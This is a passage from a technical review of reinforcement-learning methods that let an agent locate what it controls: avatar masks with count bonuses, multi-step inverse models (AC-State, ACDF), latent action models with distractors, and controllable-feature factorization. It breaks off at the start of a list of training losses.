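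They compared the estimates with the avatar's true position, which they read from the console's memory, in Montezuma's Revenge, Seaquest, Hero and Venture. The estimate was typically one or two cells away, which is fairly coarse, since a cell covers about 18 by 23 pixels of the original screen. Always guessing the centre would be off by 3.4 cells on average if the avatar were equally likely to be in any cell. In Montezuma's Revenge the error rose when the agent first reached the second room, after about 10 million steps, and soon fell again.

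### Rewarding the agent for new places

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before it scores anything, so one that learns only from the score has almost nothing to learn from. Choi and colleagues added a bonus for taking the avatar to places it had seldom been:

$$r^+(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\#(\psi(s))}}, \qquad \psi(s) = (x, y, c, R).$$

Here $\#$ counts how often the agent has been in situation $\psi(s)$, including this time. The first visit earns a bonus of 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. The agent maximises a weighted sum of this bonus and the game's own reward.

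The position $(x,y)$ comes from the mask. In games with several rooms, the same position can occur in each, so the team added a room label $c$. They compressed each picture into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, grouped similar pictures, and used the group as the label. $R$ is the reward collected so far. Once the agent has picked up the key and earned 100 points, every place in the first room counts as new again, so the agent has a reason to go back across the room to the door.

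The table shows the best average scores over 100 million steps, with three runs per game. The learner in every column is A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | No bonus | Bonus without positions | Positions from the mask | True positions and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Frostbite | 1,099 | 941 | 4,260 | 4,418 |
| Hero | 34,352 | 34,046 | 36,827 | 36,765 |
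| Montezuma's Revenge | 13 | 9 | 6,635 | 6,600 |
| Private Eye | 574 | 5,458 | 5,316 | 24,296 |
| Q*bert | 19,620 | 21,587 | 23,962 | 24,422 |
| Seaquest | 2,401 | 2,056 | 5,169 | 6,113 |
| Venture | 0 | 77 | 204 | 1,100 |

The results on Montezuma's Revenge are the best evidence that finding the avatar helps. The bonus was useless there without positions. Positions from the mask worked as well as true ones, so an error of a cell or two did no harm. Replacing the mask's positions with random coordinates worked about as well as using no positions, so not just any finer division of the counter would have helped. The agent still scored 6,558 without the accumulated reward. But the team did not test positions without room labels, and the labels probably matter a great deal in a game with so many rooms.

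In Freeway and Private Eye, the bonus did just as well without positions, so the mask added nothing. The large gap between 5,316 and 24,296 in Private Eye could come from the mask or from the grouping of rooms, because the agent with true positions also received true room numbers. Many rooms in that game look so alike that the grouping often confused them.

In Venture, the definition of a "new" situation seems to have mattered more than the accuracy of the mask. Removing the accumulated reward from the counter while keeping the mask's positions raised the score from 204 to 1,374, which is higher than with true positions. Errors in the mask may also have contributed to the score of 204, since the avatar is only a few pixels in size and the room labels were nearly perfect. With three runs per game, some of these score differences may be luck.

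With a stronger learner, PPO, and five times as many steps, the method scored 11,618 in Montezuma's Revenge, even though the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. PPO without the bonus scored 29 in the team's own runs, but another group had reported 1,797 for it. Go-Explore, an algorithm that first returns to a promising situation and then explores from there, has since surpassed these scores. When Stanley and Clune (2018) announced it in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, they put the best earlier average at 11,347. UBC (2021) reported that the algorithm had beaten the human world record.

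### Cues that give the action away

The model can reduce its loss by using anything on the screen that reveals the action, even if it is not the avatar. Some gameplay videos include a small picture of a gamepad that lights up as the player presses buttons. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such videos and trained a network that correctly read the buttons from the picture in 96% of frames. Before training a game-playing model on the videos, they covered the gamepad so that the model could not read the actions from it.

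An attentive dynamics model given frames that show the gamepad would probably put its mask there, because the gamepad, like the joystick picture described earlier, shows which key was pressed more reliably than the avatar does. Covering the gamepad works if someone knows it is there, and programs such as the one in *GameScrub* (2026) can remove many kinds of overlay from recorded games. An agent on its own could at least detect a possible problem if the cell with the most weight never changed, however long the agent held down a direction key.

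Other misleading cues are part of the game world. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025), retouching only the cracks in a tree trunk made an inverse model predict the wrong action. The cracks presumably show that the player is chopping. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) trained inverse models on the racing game Trackmania and plotted where the models' attention fell. In one correct prediction of braking, the evidence included skid marks on the road. Skid marks depend on the player's actions, so they are valid evidence by the definition of control, but a program that took them for the avatar would locate the avatar behind the car.

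### When the agent controls several things

The weights in Choi and colleagues' mask add up to 1, so one cell can gain weight only if others lose it, and the counter uses only the cell with the largest weight. If two characters make identical moves, either one is enough to predict the action, so the loss does not favor one over the other or reward including both. If each of two joysticks moves a different character, predicting the action requires both characters, but the model still reports only one position.

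In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) used pictures of coloured dots to study what a network retains when trained with an inverse loss. Their network compresses each picture into 64 numbers and learns to predict both the action and the next compressed picture. When the agent moved two dots independently, the compressed pictures varied in four dimensions, two for each dot. When the two dots moved together, the compressed pictures varied in only two. They also varied in two when the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, so the network had left out the random dot.

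A randomly moving dot is an easy distractor to drop, though, because keeping it would have made the next compressed picture harder to predict. Keeping a car that moves at a steady speed would not add this difficulty. Ivashkov and colleagues also warn that the network may keep an uncontrolled object if the agent's habits make it correlate with the agent's actions. The result also gives only the number of controlled quantities, not their locations. *CF-JEPA* (2026) goes further, using an inverse loss to divide the compressed state into controllable and uncontrollable parts, while *EnvRL* (2026) uses the same one-step prediction to teach agents how their actions change their surroundings.

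*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) keeps the map but removes the competition between cells, so it can mark several regions as controlled. It divides the picture into 8 by 8 cells and gives each cell its own probability of staying visible. These probabilities define a mask, and the rest of the agent receives only what the mask lets through. A penalty on the average probability keeps the visible area small, and an inverse loss stops the mask from hiding everything. For a simulated cheetah, the mask kept the legs visible and hid the torso. The torso moves too, but the legs are enough to infer the action. Without the inverse loss, the mask was diffuse.

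With random photographs in the background, this agent averaged 490 points over six tasks, against 397 for DreamerV3, the agent it was based on. With plain backgrounds, it averaged 708 against DreamerV3's 777. On one plain-background task, a running robot, it scored 474 against 724, although Islam and Huber describe the overall plain-background result as a match. They acknowledge that the parts of a picture that best reveal the action may not be those that matter most for the reward.

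A finer mask can outline a body. In Feng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Vidar*, the body is a robot with two arms. One network produces a mask over the pixels, and a second predicts the action from the pixels that remain. The loss is

$$\ell(\hat a - a) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error in the action and $\|m\|_1$ the size of the mask $m$. Nobody labelled the arms, but the masks settled on them, even in front of reflective cupboards that were not in the training data. With the mask, predictions were accurate enough in 49.0% of tests, compared with 24.3% for a network without one, although both had scored 99.9% in training. The "actions" here are joint positions, which a single picture can show. The method is therefore closer to Chen and colleagues' matching of postures to joint angles than to detecting what a command has changed.

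In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) instead start by dividing the scene into objects. A network trained without labels groups the pixels into a fixed number of *slots*, ideally one per object. Using a small number of recordings that include the actions, they fit a linear regression for each slot to predict the action from that slot, and keep the slot with the lowest error. They then train a latent action model, which needs no record of the actions, on that slot alone.

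On four simulated robots with videos playing in the background, this raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.24, where 1 is the score of an agent trained on all the true actions. Without the background videos the score was 0.35, so choosing a slot recovered about half of the loss they caused. In tasks with a robot arm, one slot held both the arm and the objects it handled, which the team attributes to recordings in which they moved together with little variation. The recordings also came from experts, so a slot might predict the action because the expert was responding to the object in it, as the skilled Freeway player responds to cars.

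### First-person views and predictable players

In a first-person game, there may be no avatar on the screen for a mask to find, and nearly every pixel changes when the player turns. Pillai and colleagues compared Trackmania, which shows the car from behind, with Cyberpunk 2077, which shows the world through the character's eyes. Their model takes five frames and an estimate of how far each pixel moved between them, and predicts which of five keys the player was holding in the middle frame. The average F1 score over the keys was 0.79 for Trackmania and 0.62 for Cyberpunk 2077, even though the model trained on an hour of Cyberpunk and only 25 minutes of Trackmania. Cyberpunk is also a more varied game, so the viewpoint may not account for the whole difference.

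However, some of the errors clearly involved the camera. In two of the Cyberpunk examples, the player walked backwards and the model predicted "forward". A similar error occurred in Trackmania when a car was stuck against a barrier. The player was reversing to the right, but the camera's movement led the model to predict "forward" and "left". Measuring how far each pixel moved does not show whether the player or the camera caused the movement. Other key presses barely changed the screen, such as braking in mid-air or steering into a wall, which only turns the wheels slightly. If the effect appears later, a model that spans several steps may be able to use it.

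Pillai and colleagues suspect that their best inverse model partly learned what players usually do (the policy term in Bayes' rule) rather than how the keys change the picture. They compared it with a network trained to play Trackmania, which has to choose its keys before their effects appear on the screen. The player network typically agreed with human players with an F1 score of about 0.9 for "forward" and 0.8 for "left" and "right". The inverse model, whose input included what happened next, scored 0.92, 0.87 and 0.87. This problem is hard to avoid when a program learns from other people's videos, but an agent looking for its own avatar can avoid it by training the inverse model only on its random key presses.

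## Separating the controllable state from a background that moves by itself

An inverse model can learn to ignore traffic, but it may also ignore things the agent controls, such as the agent's choice of room. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) proposes a formal model for studying when a method keeps everything the agent controls and drops the rest. The paper's example is an agent with a camera walking beside a pond. The agent controls its position on the path, but the picture also contains ducks, ripples and changing light.

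The model splits the hidden state of the world into an endogenous part $s$, here the agent's position, and an exogenous part $\xi$, here the ducks and everything like them. The two parts change separately:

$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\; T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

The agent sees only a picture $x$, which depends on both parts. Under the model's assumptions, no picture could come from two different hidden states, so some function $f^\star$ recovers $s$ from $x$. The agent must learn this function, called an *encoder*, without being told what $s$ is.

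Here "exogenous" is stricter than "uncontrolled", because $\xi$ must also have no effect on $s$. The cars in Freeway move regardless of what the player does, but they knock the chicken back, so in this model they belong to $s$. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a divided road, where a driver can ignore the cars on the far side of the barrier. A perfect encoder would therefore keep the avatar and anything that can affect it.

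### Why predicting pictures keeps the ducks

An *autoencoder* compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Training penalises errors in every pixel, so the code stores whatever reduces the total error most. If a television behind a robot arm changes more pixels than the arm does, the code will describe the television first.

Predicting the next picture has the same problem, since the ducks are in that picture too. Ducks swim, so their current positions help predict their next ones, and a model has reason to keep them in its summary of the present. It could leave them out if the ducks jumped to random places at every step. Efroni and colleagues show that even a model that only has to tell real pairs of consecutive pictures from fake ones will use the ducks, because they are usually in the wrong place in a fake pair. Such a model can end up with a separate state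 for every combination of the agent's position and the ducks' positions.

An agent could instead learn a complete model of the scene, divide it into the part it controls and the exogenous part, and discard the latter. *Agent-Controller Representations* (2022) notes that this works in principle, but the agent first has to learn how background objects, such as ducks, behave.

The more recent *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) leaves the forward model unchanged and subtracts its average prediction over all actions from its prediction for each action. This exactly cancels whatever the predictions have in common. Corcoll and colleagues did much the same with changes in pixels. The method also works on a model that someone else has already trained, but it does not remove distractors whose motion correlates with the action.

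### A corridor with three labels

Predicting the action avoids the ducks, but one step is too short to reveal everything about the agent's position. Take a corridor of six cells with a wall at each end, and suppose an encoder gives the cells only three labels:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A | B | C | A | B | C |

Moving right changes A to B, B to C or C to A, and moving left does the reverse. Pressing "left" against the left wall gives A followed by A, and pressing "right" against the right wall gives C followed by C. Each pair of labels that can occur therefore matches exactly one key. A one-step inverse model can predict every key correctly from these labels, so its training objective doesn't require it to distinguish cell 2 from cell 5. An agent that explored by counting labels would treat the whole corridor as explored after three cells.

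A *multi-step* inverse model receives the current picture and one from $k$ steps later, and predicts the first action the agent took after the current picture. If the agent starts in cell 2 and is in cell 1 two steps later, it must have pressed "left" first (and then bumped into the wall). If it is in cell 4, it must have pressed "right" first. Cells 1 and 4 both have the label A, so a model with three labels can only guess the first action, and training will push the encoder to separate the two cells. With $k = 3$, training separates cells 2 and 5 in the same way.

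Efroni and colleagues' own algorithm predicts the whole sequence of actions that led to a picture, and treats two sequences as equivalent if the picture doesn't reveal which one the agent took. They tested it on a "combination lock" with ten actions, where one wrong choice ruins the attempt. It solved locks up to 40 steps long, while none of five other methods got past 10 steps within 500,000 attempts. The number of attempts it needs does not depend directly on how complicated the background is. But the agent has to restart from essentially the same place each time, which few robots can do.

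### AC-State

Lamb and colleagues removed the need for restarts with a method called AC-State, which can learn from one continuous recording. It trains an encoder $f$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P\big(a_t \mid f(x_t),\, f(x_{t+k}),\, k\big)\big],$$

with $k$ drawn at random from 1 to some maximum $K$. On its own, this loss doesn't discard anything. An encoder that gave every picture its own label would predict the action as well as possible and keep every duck. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder with the *fewest* labels among those with the lowest loss. In practice, the network rounds its output to the nearest entry in a limited list, and an extra penalty discourages it from passing on information about the picture.

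The first half of the proof shows that once the predictor has the agent's start and end positions, information about the ducks can't improve its prediction, so the best encoder need not keep it. The second half shows that any encoder with fewer labels than there are controllable states must merge two states whose difference matters for the prediction. Together they imply that AC-State finds exactly $s$, given unlimited data and the following assumptions. The number of controllable states must be finite, each action must have a definite result, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other within $D$ steps. The agent must also try every action everywhere, without reacting to the background.

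In the main experiment, a real robot arm moved randomly among nine positions for six hours in front of a television, flashing lights, drinking-bird toys and people walking about. Lamb and colleagues measured how well each method's code revealed the arm's position, and how much the movements the method learned differed from the real ones.

| Method | Position recovered | Error in learned movements |
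|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 21% | 82% |
| Predicting the next picture | 21% | 76% |
| Contrastive learning | 33% | 66% |
| One-step inverse model | 87% | 17% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row of the grid, as the theory predicts. To see what AC-State had kept, the team trained a second network to reconstruct the camera image from AC-State's label alone. The arm appeared in the right place and the television screen was blank. This reconstruction is the closest the method comes to locating an avatar, since a label such as "state 7" doesn't identify the pixels it came from.

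Another experiment showed nine mazes side by side, each with its own agent, and only one of the nine responded to AC-State's actions. After 3,000 steps, the encoder had almost perfectly learned that agent's position and ignored the others. This resembles the earlier puzzle with four identical squares, but it is easier because each agent stayed in its own maze, so a single picture was enough to tell them apart. When identical squares share a grid, one picture does not show which of them is the avatar, so the function $f^\star$ doesn't exist. The learning agent would have to follow the squares over time.

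In a harder version of the mazes, a third of the actions sent the agent back to its starting corner, so it had less than a 2% chance of making ten random moves without a reset. AC-State used the map it had learned so far to plan routes to places it had rarely visited, and reached all 68 positions within 25,000 steps. With encoders that learned from pictures, the agent reached 20 to 25 positions.

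In practice, the method needed some spare labels to learn the movements without error, although 68 labels are enough in theory for the 68 positions. The error in the learned movements was 25% with 50 labels, 4% with 70, and zero with 80.

The assumptions exclude many ordinary problems. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that when a robot handles several objects, there are too many combinations of positions to label each one, and that a robot that can get permanently stuck violates the requirement that every state be reachable from every other. The current version of Freeway violates the requirement that actions have deterministic results, because it sometimes repeats the previous action. Newer models with continuous states lose the guarantee. Ivashkov and colleagues, who trained the one-step model on coloured dots, point out that their setting meets almost none of the conditions of the multi-step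 proofs. *CF-JEPA* reports that its divided code makes a model more robust than a standard inverse loss does.

### Two loops that defeat it

AC-State can fail even when all the assumptions hold. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives two reasons, which two small loops can illustrate.

An agent stands at a junction J. Pressing "left" takes it round a loop through b and c and back to J. Pressing "right" takes it round a shorter loop, through d and back to J. Everywhere else, either key moves it to the next point on its loop.

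```
left:    J -> b -> c -> J
right:   J -> d -> J
```

The agent can get from any place to any other within three steps, so by Lamb and colleagues' argument $K = 3$ should be enough. But in the first three steps from J, the agent can be at c only after two steps, and at d only after one or three. The predictor is given $k$, so it does not need to distinguish c from d, and the encoder with the fewest labels merges them. Four is the smallest number of steps after which the agent could be at either place. It is at c if it took the short loop first and at d if it took the long one, so a model with $K = 4$ has to separate them.

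Levine and colleagues define the *witness distance* of two states as the smallest number of steps after which an agent from a single starting point could be in either. They prove that this distance, when finite, is at most $2D^2 + D$, and that a maximum horizon below roughly $D^2/2$ can fail. For $D = 20$, the safe maximum horizon is 820 steps. After that many random steps, the first action will usually have very little effect on the agent's state, so this guarantee would be hard to use.

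The second failure is worse, because no value of $K$ fixes it. Make both loops the same length:

```
left:    J -> b -> c -> J
right:   J -> d -> e -> J
```

These movements are *periodic*, since the agent returns to J every three steps whatever it does. No starting point leads to both b and c in the same number of steps, so AC-State can use one label for b and c and another for d and e. The second picture's label still shows which way the agent went, but not whether its next step will take it back to J.

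Levine and colleagues' repair, ACDF, adds a forward model that predicts the next *label*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P\big(f(x_{t+1}) \mid f(x_t),\, a_t\big)\big].$$

If b and c share a label, the next label is sometimes the same one and sometimes J's. The forward model can't predict which, so merging b and c now raises the loss. Because this model predicts labels rather than pictures, encoding the ducks again doesn't lower its loss. Levine and colleagues prove that the combination finds a correct encoder if $K$ is large enough. In a periodic version of the nine mazes, ACDF learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 training runs, and AC-State in 1 of 20. In the original mazes, both succeeded in every run.

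Periodicity also complicates an example that Lamb and colleagues used against one-step models. They arranged six positions in a ring and merged opposite ones, which gives the same three labels as in the corridor. But every move on the ring takes the agent between an odd and an even position, whichever key it presses. Whether the position is odd or even therefore evolves by itself, as the ducks do, and merging opposite positions is correct under the model's definitions. The corridor is a real counterexample only because the agent can bump into a wall, which breaks the alternation.

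Levine and colleagues describe the failures of AC-State as "edge cases". AC-State works with $K = D$ if the agent can stay put in at least one state. It would therefore usually work for an avatar that can stand still, but might not for a plane in flight. They also found that the forward model reduced the data needed in cases where AC-State would eventually have succeeded without it.

### When the player watches the ducks

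All these proofs require that the recorded actions do not depend on the background, whereas the skilled Freeway player's actions depended on the traffic. Randomising the action that the model has to predict is enough for a one-step model but not for a multi-step model.

Suppose the agent is halfway along the path by the pond and takes its first step left or right at random. It then goes left if there are ducks on the bank and right if there are none. If it is back where it began after these two steps, it must have gone right first if there are ducks and left first if there are none. Knowing whether there are ducks therefore reveals the first action exactly, even though that action was random, so an encoder that keeps this information will have a lower loss. The earlier compromise, in which the agent acts at random on every tenth step and counts only those steps, can therefore fail here unless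 the agent also ignores the ducks on the steps in between.

Lamb and colleagues' exploring agent has this weakness. It takes one random action and then follows a plan based on its encoder, so the plan may depend on any background the encoder has kept. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold in practice.

The assumption that actions don't depend on the background will often fail in recordings of people. Earlier researchers defended it by arguing that experts don't base decisions on noise, but the background in this model can include things that matter to the person acting. A traffic light is exogenous because the driver can't change it and it doesn't physically stop the car, but nearly every driver reacts to it. An encoder trained to predict human drivers' actions would probably keep the light, which is useful for driving but misleading about what the driver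 controls.

### Video without a record of the actions

Most video doesn't come with the actions at all. In a latent action model, an inverse part computes the short code $z$ that stands in for the action, and a forward part tries to rebuild the second frame $o'$ from the first frame $o$ and the code:

$$z = g(o, o'), \qquad \hat o' = h(o, z), \qquad \text{loss} = \|\hat o' - o'\|^2.$$

If only the avatar moves, the most compact code for the change between frames is the avatar's action. Researchers then train a player to predict the code from the current frame, and use a few recordings with known actions to learn which code matches which key.

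If the ducks move too, the code has to describe them. Their next positions appear only in the second frame, so any information the forward part needs about them has to pass through $z$. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* proves, for a linear version of the model, that when the background varies in every direction, every code that achieves the lowest loss contains information about it.

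The same paper tests a nonlinear model on pairs of videos that show different robots making the same movements. The researchers gave the inverse part the current frame of one robot and the next frame of the other. If the code had contained only the action, the forward part would have drawn the first robot in its new position. Instead, it drew something much closer to the second robot, because the code was carrying the picture itself. The prediction's quality fell by 7.3 decibels when they compared it with the first robot's real next frame, but by only 1.9 decibels when they compared it with the second robot's.

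In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much distractors harm latent action learning. They used 5,000 recordings of each of four simulated robots, with videos playing behind the robots, a shaking camera and changing colours. LAPO, a standard latent action model, did worse than an agent that simply imitated the few recordings that came with actions.

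Several changes then improved LAPO. The inverse part now used frames up to ten steps ahead, as in AC-State, which doubled the quality of the codes. The model also predicted a compressed version of the next frame instead of rebuilding the picture. The most surprising change was to enlarge the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. AC-State needs a tight limit on its labels to exclude the background, but it is trained with the true actions. Without them, a tight limit can exclude the action instead, because the background explains more of the change between frames. Together, the changes made the true action eight times easier to read from the code, by the paper's measure. Yet the agents' scores at most doubled, probably because an agent that imitates such a large code has to imitate the background as well.

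Labelling a small share of the data with true actions helped most. Nikulin and colleagues already needed some labelled recordings to translate codes into real actions in the last stage. When they also used those recordings to train the latent action model, performance improved about fourfold on average. With labels for 2.5% of the data, the score reached 0.44. The labels also made smaller codes practical. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them.

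The 2.5% share still amounts to 128 recordings of 1,000 steps each. Even with the labels, the team could reconstruct the background videos from the model's internal summary of each frame, whereas a multi-step inverse model trained on true actions had dropped them entirely. When most of the video came from other robots, the method did no better than imitating the labelled recordings alone. The conditions were also favourable in one respect, because the expert programs that made the recordings received joint positions and no information about the distractors, so they couldn't react to them as people in real videos do.

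In 2026, researchers looked for ways to do without the labels. *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* first tested an ideal case, in which the model saw cluttered frames but had to predict a clean version of the next one. Its codes became as good as those learned from clean video, so the problem was the prediction target. Real videos have no clean versions, so the researchers used prompted vision-language models to supply a substitute. *Segment to Focus* guides the model with outlines of objects, and *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* limits the information in the code, for instance by adding noise to it. Prompts and outlines come close to assuming which entity the agent controls, because someone has to decide which object matters. Limiting the information doesn't require that decision, but it can't separate actions from background motion.

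A recording of the nine mazes shows all nine agents wandering about, and without the key presses a viewer can't tell which one the player controlled. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) gets around this by comparing videos of two different players in the same environment. Suppose one player usually turns left at the first junction and the other usually turns right. The controlled agent will then behave differently in the two sets of videos, while the other eight behave the same in both. A program trained to guess who was playing will learn to rely on the controlled agent, because nothing else in the picture helps.

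CRAFT, an algorithm based on this idea, provably finds the controllable state from a limited amount of video, and it has been demonstrated on a toy problem. The two players must act differently in every state, and neither may react to the background. The background must also follow the same rules in both sets of video, because if one player recorded in the morning and the other in the evening, the light would be the easiest way to tell them apart.

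## Learning one feature for each thing the agent can change separately

AC-State gives each controllable state its own label. If an agent moves a dot around a grid of 12 by 12 cells, "state 7" and "state 8" might be neighbouring cells or opposite corners, and the labels don't separate the dot's column from its row. An agent with one feature for the column and another for the row has to learn the effect of "right" on only 12 columns instead of 144 cells, because "right" raises the column by one whatever row the dot is in.

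In *Independently Controllable Features*, Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) proposed learning these features from the agent's ability to change them. They paired each feature with its own policy and trained the two together so that the policy changes that feature and leaves the others unchanged.

### Selectivity

Let $f_k(s)$ be the value of feature $k$ in picture $s$, and let $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ be the policy paired with it. The *selectivity* of feature $k$ under action $a$ is

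$$\text{sel}(s,a,k) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\frac{\Delta_k}{\sum_j \Delta_j}\right], \qquad \Delta_k = |f_k(s') - f_k(s)|,$$

where the average runs over the pictures $s'$ that might follow. The top of the fraction is the change in feature $k$, and the bottom is the total change in all the features. Selectivity is 1 if only feature $k$ changes and 0 if it stays still while others change.

Suppose the two features are $f_1 = x$ (the dot's column) and $f_2 = y$ (its row). Pressing "right" changes $f_1$ by 1 and $f_2$ by 0, so the selectivity of $f_1$ is $1/(1+0) = 1$. If the features are instead $f_1 = x+y$ and $f_2 = x-y$, pressing "right" changes both by 1, so each has a selectivity of 1/2. The table gives the higher of the two selectivities for each key.

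| Features | "right" | "up" | "up and right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $x+y$ and $x-y$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A diagonal key does no harm if the agent also has horizontal and vertical keys, because each policy can choose the key that suits its feature. But an agent with only diagonal keys would learn $x+y$ and $x-y$ instead of $x$ and $y$. Which features count as separate depends on the agent's actions, and these features may differ from the ones a person would use to describe the scene.

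An autoencoder can't choose between the two rows of the table, because either pair of features is enough to rebuild the picture. Selectivity can choose, but it doesn't guarantee that the features keep enough information. Suppose $f_1$ is 0 in even columns and 1 in odd ones, and $f_2$ does the same for rows. Every sideways step changes only $f_1$ and every vertical step changes only $f_2$, so both have perfect selectivity, yet they don't show where the dot is. Bengio and colleagues therefore train for both goals at once. In the slightly simpler version in *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), the quantity to minimise is

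$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac12\|s - g(f(s))\|^2\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\text{sel}(s,a,k)\Big].$$

Here $g$ is a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the features, and $\lambda$ is the weight on selectivity. The reconstruction term also makes the features keep information about things the agent can't change, such as walls. Each policy's reward is the selectivity of its feature, while the encoder is trained to make that feature respond more selectively to the actions the policy currently takes. A feature that happens to respond slightly more to "right" than to other keys can therefore come to specialise in it.

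Selectivity has a serious flaw for an agent looking for its avatar, because it measures how much a feature changes but doesn't account for how much it would have changed anyway. In the tiny Freeway, suppose the two features are the chicken's row and the car's column. After "up", both change by 1, so each has a selectivity of 1/2. After the no-op, only the car moves, so its selectivity is 1. The car therefore scores higher than the chicken under a policy of doing nothing.

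### Squares, digits and a switch

The experiments avoided this problem because nothing in their worlds moved by itself. In the simplest one, the agent moved a 2-by-2-pixel square around a 12-by-12 grid. The researchers used *directed* selectivity, which counts only increases in a feature, so moving right and moving left needed separate features. Two of the four learned features followed the square's vertical position and two followed its horizontal position. A plain autoencoder rebuilt the pictures properly but did not learn the coordinates as separate features. The method still worked when up to half of the agent's actions failed or were replaced at random.

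Bengio and colleagues then added keys for a diagonal move and for making the square lighter or darker, along with a second "down" key. Each policy quickly settled on one action. The two "down" keys had the same selectivity, so the policy for moving down could use either.

*Independently Controllable Factors* also tested selectivity without the reconstruction term. The agent had eight keys, which moved two handwritten digits in four directions each. One digit was always odd and the other always even, so the network could tell them apart. For each of the digits' four coordinates, at least one feature varied almost linearly with the coordinate, though training was slower than with reconstruction.

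A fixed list of features is awkward if the number of objects varies, because feature 3 may have nothing to refer to in some scenes. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, replaced the list with a vector $\phi$ that describes an intended change. A network proposes possible changes for the current scene, and a policy tries to carry one out. Its reward is

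$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{A(h',h,\phi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}[A(h',h,\varphi)]}\right],$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the encoded scenes before and after, and $A$ scores how well the result matches an intention. The reward is high if the result fits the agent's actual intention $\phi$ better than the other intentions $\varphi$ it might have had. On average, it is at most the mutual information between the intention and the result.

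In a small maze game, this method found four kinds of change, one for each direction. It had no separate kind for a "down and left" key because "down" and "left" already covered it. In another example, five steps long, the agent appeared to be trying to go down two cells and keep toggling a switch. When a random action knocked the agent off the switch, the policy brought it back. But the network proposed only some of the possible changes, and Thomas and colleagues describe their algorithm as unstable. These papers mostly show their results as pictures of learned features, so the features' accuracy is hard to judge.

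### A lamp with two switches

In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026) fix the problem with the car by comparing each action with a no-op. They call their method *Action-Controllable Factorization* (ACF). A *factor* is one variable of the hidden state, such as the dot's column.

Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour, which is either warm or cold. The lamp occasionally turns on or off or changes colour by itself. Suppose that the lamp is off and warm, and that if the agent does nothing, the power changes with probability 0.05 and the colour with probability 0.10. If the agent flips the power switch, the power changes with probability 0.95 and the colour still changes with probability 0.10.

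| Next state | Probability after no-op | Probability after power switch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, warm | 0.045 | 0.855 | 19 |
| on, cold | 0.005 | 0.095 | 19 |
| off, warm | 0.855 | 0.045 | 1/19 |
| off, cold | 0.095 | 0.005 | 1/19 |

The ratio depends on whether the lamp is on, but not on its colour. In general, suppose the factors change independently given the current state $s$, and action $a$ affects only factor $j$. Every other factor follows the same distribution as it would after the no-op $a_0$, so its terms cancel:

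$$\frac{T(s' \mid s,a)}{T(s' \mid s,a_0)} = \frac{\prod_i T(s'_i \mid s,a)}{\prod_i T(s'_i \mid s,a_0)} = \frac{T(s'_j \mid s,a)}{T(s'_j \mid s,a_0)}.$$

The agent sees pictures rather than factors. Let $x = o(s)$ be the picture of state $s$, and assume that $o$ is smooth, with a smooth inverse. Factors and pictures can use different scales, which changes probability densities. If $x = 2s$, for example, the same probability covers twice the range, so the density halves. For many dimensions the correction is

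$$T(x' \mid x,a) = V(x')\,T(s' \mid s,a), \qquad V(x') = \big|\det(J^\top J)\big|^{1/2},$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $o^{-1}$ at $x'$. $V$ may be extremely complicated, but it depends only on the next picture and not on the action. It therefore appears on both sides of the fraction and cancels:

$$\frac{T(x' \mid x,a)}{T(x' \mid x,a_0)} = \frac{V(x')\,T(s' \mid s,a)}{V(x')\,T(s' \mid s,a_0)} = \frac{T(s'_j \mid s,a)}{T(s'_j \mid s,a_0)}.$$

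So the agent can calculate something that depends on a single hidden factor without knowing how the factors produce the picture. It can also estimate the ratio without predicting pictures, by training a classifier to distinguish changes that followed the action from changes that followed the no-op. If the agent flips the power switch as often as it does nothing, then when the lamp comes on, the best classifier estimates a probability of 0.95 that the switch was flipped. The odds are 19 to 1, which is the ratio in the table.

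### The losses

ACF's encoder turns a picture into features $z_1, \dots, z_K$. For each feature, a small network outputs an *energy* $E(z'_i, a, z)$, which is a log-probability up to a constant. The model adds these up:

$$T(z' \mid z,a) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i E(z'_i, a, z)\Big).$$

Training combines four losses:

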